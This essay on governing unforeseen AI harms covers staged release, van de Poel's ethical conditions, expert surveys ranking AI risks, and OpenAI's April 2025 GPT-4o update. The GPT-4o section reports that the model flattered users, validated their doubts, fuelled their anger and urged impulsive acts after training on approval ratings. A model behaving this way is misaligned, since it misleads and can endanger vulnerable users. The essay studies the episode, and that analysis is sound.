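A trial that the people affected have not agreed to needs some other justification. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) regards introducing any technology with little operating experience behind it as a social experiment. This included Google Glass but does not include a new bridge of a familiar design.

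Medical researchers ask each volunteer for informed consent. Van de Poel doubts that this can work for new technologies, because developers often can't identify everyone they will affect, and a single objector could veto something that benefits millions. People also can't give informed consent to risks that nobody knows about. He instead derives sixteen conditions from four principles of medical ethics.

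| Principle | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Avoid harm | (1) No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; (2) monitoring that respects privacy; (3) ability and willingness to adapt or stop; (4) containment of risks as far as reasonably possible; (5) deliberate, gradual scaling up; (6) flexibility, with no lock-in; (7) no damage to resilience |
| Do good | (8) Reasonable expectation of social benefits; (9) clear responsibility for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment |
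| Respect autonomy | (10) Informed subjects; (11) approval by democratically legitimate bodies; (12) influence for subjects over the experiment; (13) freedom to withdraw |
| Justice | (14) Vulnerable people excluded, specially protected or given particular benefits; (15) fair distribution of hazards and benefits; (16) reversible harm or, failing that, compensation |

The list combines the two policies. Condition 1 is precautionary because it requires developers to exhaust laboratory and field tests first. Conditions 5 to 7 come from Collingridge, Wildavsky and other advocates of small steps. Condition 11 replaces individual consent with a collective decision. A majority could vote to put all the risk on a minority, so conditions 12 to 16 protect individuals and vulnerable groups.

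Van de Poel intends these conditions as duties that stronger moral reasons can override, not as a checklist. The benefits department's fraud model shows why some flexibility is necessary. Condition 13 requires that people can withdraw from the experiment, but claimants can't do so without giving up money they need. The department could come close to meeting it by letting any claimant ask for a person to assess the claim without the score.

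### Everyone now, or 1% first

Condition 5, gradual scaling up, takes time. Whether it is worth the delay depends on its option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information.

Suppose a company has an update that will bring 100 units of benefit if it is harmless. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw. In that case it brings no benefit and does *H* units of lasting harm if it reaches everyone. The company could first try it on 1% of users. The delay would cost 4 of the 100 units. A flawed update would do 1% of the harm during the trial, and the trial would have an 80% chance of revealing the flaw. If it didn't, the company would release the update to everyone and the full harm would follow. The expected values are:

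Everyone now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × *H* = 90 − 0.1*H*

1% first: 0.9 × 96 − 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.2) × *H* = 86.4 − 0.021*H*

The two are equal when *H* is about 46. If the flaw does 500 units of damage, *H* is only 20 when the company can repair 96% of it, for example by refunding wrong charges, and 500 when it can't repair any. The last row shows a much larger irreversible harm.

| Lasting harm at full release | Everyone now | 1% first | Never release |
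| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (mostly repaired) | **88.0** | 86.0 | 0 |
| 500 (irreversible) | 40.0 | **75.9** | 0 |
| 5,000 (irreversible) | −410.0 | −18.6 | **0** |

The first two rows differ only in the chance of repair, which is enough to reverse the decision. In the third row, even a trial is too dangerous because it would miss one flaw in five, so the company should hold back until it has a better test.

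A company can't estimate a harm it hasn't foreseen, but it often knows whether it could undo the kind of action its algorithm takes, such as charging a customer or deleting a file. Reversibility is therefore a more practical guide than estimated harm when deciding whether to hold back or to try the algorithm and correct it.

The trial is valuable only if it can reveal the flaw. If it had no chance of doing so, trying the update on 1% first would be worth 35.9 in the second row, less than releasing it to everyone at once. OpenAI had this problem in 2025.

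### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, several times since its launch in May 2024. It trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the April version combined separate changes meant to make more use of user feedback, the model's memory of users, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

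Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The sycophantic model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

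Before release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's behaviour and of abilities such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good. The company also gave the new model to a small share of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance.

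OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls "vibe checks". Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

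The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see from users' reactions and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, slightly less than the week Dai and colleagues give.

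Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even if those concerns rest on testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also planned to run an "alpha" phase for volunteers, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### What the episode supports

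Advocates of trial and error can point to the speed of the correction. No existing test had caught the problem, but real use revealed it within days, and OpenAI could easily reverse the change because it still had the old version. The company concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it spot problems. A rule against releasing updates until somebody had ruled out every bad change in personality would have blocked the good updates too.

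Advocates of holding back can reply that OpenAI had a warning and overrode it. Waiting a week to investigate why the model felt off would have done very little harm. Withdrawing the model also could not help anyone who had already followed its advice to stop taking medication.

Staging failed here because of what OpenAI measured, not because there were too few users. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, so even 1% would have been 5 million people. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had been trained partly on those same ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will naturally do well in a test of approval, so a longer or larger trial with the same measures would probably have looked just as good. A slower rollout could have given complaints time to accumulate while fewer people were exposed, though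 users who don't know they have a different model may be slower to realise that something has changed.

The release also did badly on van de Poel's tenth condition, that subjects be informed. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release notes described them in too little detail. The alpha phase would let some people choose to take part. But volunteers may differ from the people a sycophantic chatbot endangers most, such as those who turn to it for advice when in distress. A trial that leaves those people out protects them only until the full release.

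## How experts rank the concern against other ethical challenges

Testing, monitoring and staged release all cost money, which developers and governments could instead spend on protecting privacy or reducing discrimination and job losses. How much they should spend on unforeseen side effects depends partly on how serious these are compared with those other problems. Researchers have surveyed experts on this question because no experiment can settle it.

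Unforeseen effects have appeared on lists of AI's ethical problems for at least a decade. In October 2016 the World Economic Forum published an article by Julia Bossmann on nine ethical issues in artificial intelligence. The list began with unemployment and inequality, and protecting people against unintended consequences came seventh, under the heading "Evil genies", though the order did not come from a survey. Bossmann's example was a system that is told to end cancer and does so by killing everyone on Earth.

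### One mention in the first round

The most directly relevant survey is a Delphi study that SHERPA, a research project funded by the European Union, ran between 2019 and 2020. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's anonymous answers before each new round. According to *Delphi Study Report* (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020), the project invited 231 experts and hoped for answers from about 60. It got 41 usable responses in the first round, 26 in the second and 43 in the third.

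In the first round, researchers asked respondents for the three most important ethical or human rights issues raised by AI and big data. Nineteen named a lack of transparency, and 17 each named privacy and bias. Only one raised what the researchers labelled "unintended, unforeseeable adverse impacts". That person was thinking of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "perverse instantiations", in which an AI system achieves its literal goal in a way that defeats its makers' purpose. This is a much narrower concern than the side effects of ordinary software in hospitals and police stations.

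How often experts named an issue unprompted was a poor guide to how they rated it later, so a single mention is weak evidence that they thought this concern unimportant. Nobody named environmental harm in the first round, yet it ranked 18th of 39 in the second. The loss of human decision-making was the fourth most common answer in the first round, with twelve mentions, but ranked 32nd in the second. People limited to three choices name what comes to mind first, which puts unforeseen side effects at a disadvantage because nobody has thought of them yet.

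### Joint 28th of 39

In the second round, from March to June 2020, the experts rated 39 issues from 1 to 5 on three criteria: reach (how many people the issue affects), significance (how much it affects each of them) and attention (how likely it is to cause public debate). The issues came from the first round and from SHERPA's other work. Twenty-four people rated unforeseeable impacts.

| Issue | Reach | Significance | Attention | Average |
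| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse of personal data (highest) | 4.27 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 4.05 |
| Average of all 39 issues | 3.58 | 3.81 | 2.95 | 3.45 |
| Lack of accountability and liability | 3.60 | 4.00 | 2.60 | 3.40 |
| Unintended, unforeseeable adverse impacts | 3.29 | 3.67 | 2.88 | 3.28 |
| "Awakening" of AI | 2.78 | 2.74 | 3.52 | 3.01 |
| Prioritisation of the "wrong" problems (lowest) | 2.79 | 3.29 | 2.33 | 2.81 |

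Unforeseeable impacts ranked 28th out of 39 issues by score, tied with the potential for military use. Santiago and colleagues had expected both unforeseeable impacts and lack of accountability to score higher.

The average combines reach and significance with attention, which measures publicity rather than harm. The "awakening" of AI, meaning machine consciousness and superintelligence, avoided the bottom of the table only because the experts expected people to argue about it. Unforeseeable impacts ranked low even though the average included attention, their best criterion, on which they came 21st. Averaging only reach and significance would put them 30th.

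In the journal version of the study, *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) warn that many of the gaps between scores are below 0.15, too small to support an exact ranking. Ten other issues scored within 0.15 of unforeseeable impacts, which could therefore rank anywhere from 22nd to 32nd.

The list also seems to include an accidental test of how noisy the scores are. The report gives "power relations" and "power asymmetries" the same description, and 25 people rated each. One scored 3.53 and ranked 16th, while the other scored 3.67 and tied for 11th, apparently because of the label alone.

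Even an allowance of 0.15 may be too small. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1 point, which is common on a five-point scale, the average of 24 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.4. The gap between unforeseeable impacts and misuse of personal data is 0.77, so it is probably real. It is much less clear that the panel thought unforeseeable impacts were less serious than, for example, a lack of informed consent (3.33).

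The ranking also calls for caution because the experts rated the issues only once, so they couldn't revise their scores after seeing each other's, which is normally the point of a Delphi study. Most of the people invited were European. The experts also gave their ratings more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, when few members of the public had used a system that could surprise them in conversation.

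### Testing as the favourite remedy

In the second round, the experts also rated 52 possible measures for desirability, feasibility and probability. The 15 with the highest averages went forward to the third round, where each respondent could choose three for immediate action. "Methodologies for systematic and comprehensive testing of AI-based systems" came first, with votes from 16 of the 43 respondents. Guidelines and toolkits for managing projects got 13 votes, and dialogue with stakeholders got 10.

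The experts who voted for testing said that it should be common practice, that it would make ethical compliance cheaper and that it would help the public trust AI. These reasons don't suggest that they were worried about side effects. Santiago and colleagues note that nobody justified any of the 15 measures as a way to prevent or remedy harm. Only five people chose procedures for handling complaints, which can reveal harms that no tester thought to measure.

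The shortlist was also biased against legislation, because an expert who wanted a law but doubted that governments would pass it had to score it low on probability. Regulatory measures averaged 3.70 for desirability and 2.79 for probability, and none reached the third round. Impact assessments for algorithms under Europe's data protection law came closer than most, with 4.10 for desirability and 3.65 overall. SHERPA still recommended impact assessments and stronger European regulation, based on its other research. The experts were too pessimistic about some measures. They gave a binding Council of Europe convention on AI only 3.00 for probability, but the Council opened one for signature in 2024.

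### The MIT survey

In June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues published a much larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks in three rounds, and 214 of them completed all three. Each expert rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. Unlike SHERPA's panel, the experts saw the spread of the group's ratings and the reasons behind them, and could then change their own.

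For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Suppose an expert gives the five levels 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%. The mean severity is then

0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.15.

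The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity if governments and companies take no new measures.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

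The means are so close that their order hardly matters. They also understate differences at the top of the scale, because a catastrophe counts for less than twice as much as "substantial" harm, which covers 1 to 99 deaths. This is how the mean for false information can be within 0.05 of the mean for dangerous capabilities despite a much lower chance of catastrophe.

The 24 risks do not include unforeseen effects. The closest is "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail to perform reliably when conditions vary. It ranked outside the top five both for severity, with a mean of at most 3.44, and for how often experts picked it as one of their three greatest concerns. The experts still gave it, like each of the other 23 risks, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

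Those percentages may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Any overestimate matters less when comparing risks, unless specialists in some fields overestimate more than those in others.

Slow harms are particularly hard to rank. "Overreliance and unsafe use", the category that most naturally covers doctors losing skills, was eighth among the risks experts most often chose as their greatest concerns, but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have considered factors the severity scale doesn't fully capture. They also acknowledge that the scale's thresholds may be easier to picture for security failures than for gradual social change.

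Rankings also depend on who does the rating. In 2022 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 743 people representative of the US population, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners about twelve values for responsible AI, including safety. The practitioners considered the values less important than the public did and emphasised different ones. SHERPA and MIT both surveyed specialists, so a panel of patients or benefit claimants might have ranked the issues differently.

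### A way for harm to come about

A more basic problem with ranking unforeseen effects against privacy violations or bias is that the categories overlap. Privacy violations and bias are kinds of harm, while "unforeseen" describes whether an algorithm's makers expected a harm. A privacy violation or a biased result can itself be unforeseen.

Unforeseen effects are spread widely across both lists, as some of the cases in earlier sections show. The matches in this table are judgements, and some effects could fit more than one row of either list.

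| Unforeseen effect | Nearest of MIT's 24 risks | Nearest of SHERPA's 39 issues, with its place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hospital risk score ranks sick Black patients too low | Unfair discrimination | Bias and discrimination (joint 4th) |
| Software invents a detail in a patient's notes | False or misleading information | Accuracy of data (17th) |
| An eye-screening system rejects a fifth of photographs | Lack of capability or robustness | Access to public services (joint 25th) |
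| Doctors may lose skill after relying on AI | Overreliance and unsafe use | Loss of human decision-making (32nd) |
| Cars that share chargers overload them | Multi-agent risks | None close |

Three of MIT's top five risks also include harm that nobody intended. The definition of false information covers systems that "inadvertently" spread it. Dangerous capabilities can do damage through accidents as well as misuse, and competitive dynamics may lead companies to rush out unsafe and error-prone systems. An expert could therefore be very worried about unforeseen effects but show it only by giving other risks high scores.

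The AI Risk Repository, a database run by researchers at MIT, has collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It sorts them into 24 categories by kind of harm, and separately by cause, including whether the harm is intentional and whether it occurs before or after deployment. In the first version, from 2024, a little over a third of the risks were unintentional, about as many were intentional, and the rest had no specified intent. Nearly two thirds arose after deployment. These shares don't measure how much harm each type does, and a system's makers may have expected some of the unintentional harms. But the classification does show that people who write about AI risk describe unintentional harm about as often as deliberate harm.

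SHERPA's list included "unforeseeable impacts", a cause of harm, alongside the harms themselves, which makes its score hard to interpret. When experts rated bias, they presumably considered all bias, including the kind that surprises developers. Even the item on accountability mentioned a duty to identify "errors or unexpected results". If the experts tried not to count the same harm twice, "unforeseeable impacts" covered only the harms that fitted none of the other 38 issues, and 3.28 is quite a high score for what remained.

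Unforeseen harm is a much worse candidate for a place in the ranking than any of the issues around it, because every unforeseen harm is also a harm of some other kind once it happens. The other issues overlap too, but most of those overlaps are partial. A leak of medical records, for example, is a privacy violation that can lead to discrimination by employers, but plenty of privacy violations involve no discrimination. Stahl and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that many of the issues depend on one another. They suggest that this is one reason the panel never reached a consensus, and they recommend studying whole systems of technology, companies and users instead of separate issues. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* likewise concludes that many industries face overlapping risks.

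### Rating what nobody can picture

Respondents can also rate only what they can imagine. To judge the reach of privacy violations, an expert can think of data breaches and count the people affected. SHERPA's description of unforeseeable impacts, which appears in the report as "future challenges and impacts that are yet known" (presumably missing a "not"), includes no victims or mechanism. It is hard to estimate how many people something will affect without knowing what it is, which may be why the issue fell furthest below average on reach, by 0.29 points, compared with 0.14 on significance and 0.07 on attention.

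The task is still possible because people can estimate how often surprises happen without predicting the next one. Builders routinely add a contingency to a budget based on how far earlier projects overran, even though they don't know what will go wrong. Experts could similarly estimate what share of the serious harms from AI in the past five years surprised the people responsible. Researchers could partly check those estimates against incident records, though these records miss slow harms.

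The two surveys provide a little evidence on this point. SHERPA compiled its 2020 list carefully from dozens of experts, case studies and interviews, but none of the 39 descriptions mentions emotional dependence on a chatbot or harmful interactions between AI systems. Five years later, MIT's list included the first under overreliance and gave the second its own category. Different teams compiled the lists for different purposes, and neither idea was new in 2020. Trading programs had helped cause the flash crash ten years earlier. Still, a panel that knew its list had these gaps would have had reason to give unforeseeable impacts a higher score.

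### Budgets still force a choice

The best reply to these doubts is that somebody has to set priorities anyway. A regulator with ten inspectors can't investigate everything, and if it refuses to rank its concerns, it will probably send them to whichever problem was most recently in the news. Saeri and colleagues defend their own survey this way, arguing that resources are finite, risks differ in severity, and established risk management standards call for organisations to put the most effort where they expect the most harm.

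This is a good argument for setting priorities, but it doesn't follow that unforeseen effects belong on the same list as privacy and bias. A budget pays for safeguards, so the useful comparison is between safeguards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital group expects its algorithms to cause 150 units of harm next year: 50 to privacy, 30 from discrimination and 70 from clinical error. It can afford one of three equally priced programmes.

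| Programme | What it prevents | Harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger data security | 40% of the harm to privacy | 20 |
| An audit for bias | 50% of the discrimination | 15 |
| A complaints line, checks on patients' outcomes and a practised way to switch algorithms off | 15% of all three | 22.5 |

The third programme prevents the most harm overall, even though data security protects privacy better and the audit reduces discrimination more. It also guards against harms the hospital hasn't listed, a benefit the table doesn't include. A hospital that ranked only kinds of harm might never consider the programme, because it doesn't belong to any one kind.

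The result depends on the assumed 15% for the general programme. If that programme prevented only 10% of the harm, or 15 units, data security would be the better choice. The two programmes would be equal at 13.3%. Neither survey shows which figure is realistic. SHERPA's experts rated measures for desirability and feasibility but did not estimate how much harm each would prevent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about particular remedies, and they acknowledge that their ranking reflects perceived danger rather than the costs and benefits of acting on it.

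Until someone measures this, organisations could do as builders do and set aside a fixed share of the safety budget for general safeguards, then use rankings like MIT's to divide the rest among named harms. An organisation could base the share on its own history by checking how many of its past incidents were listed beforehand in a risk register or an impact assessment. If 6 of its last 20 serious incidents were in neither, spending only 2% of the budget on unlisted harms would be hard to justify.
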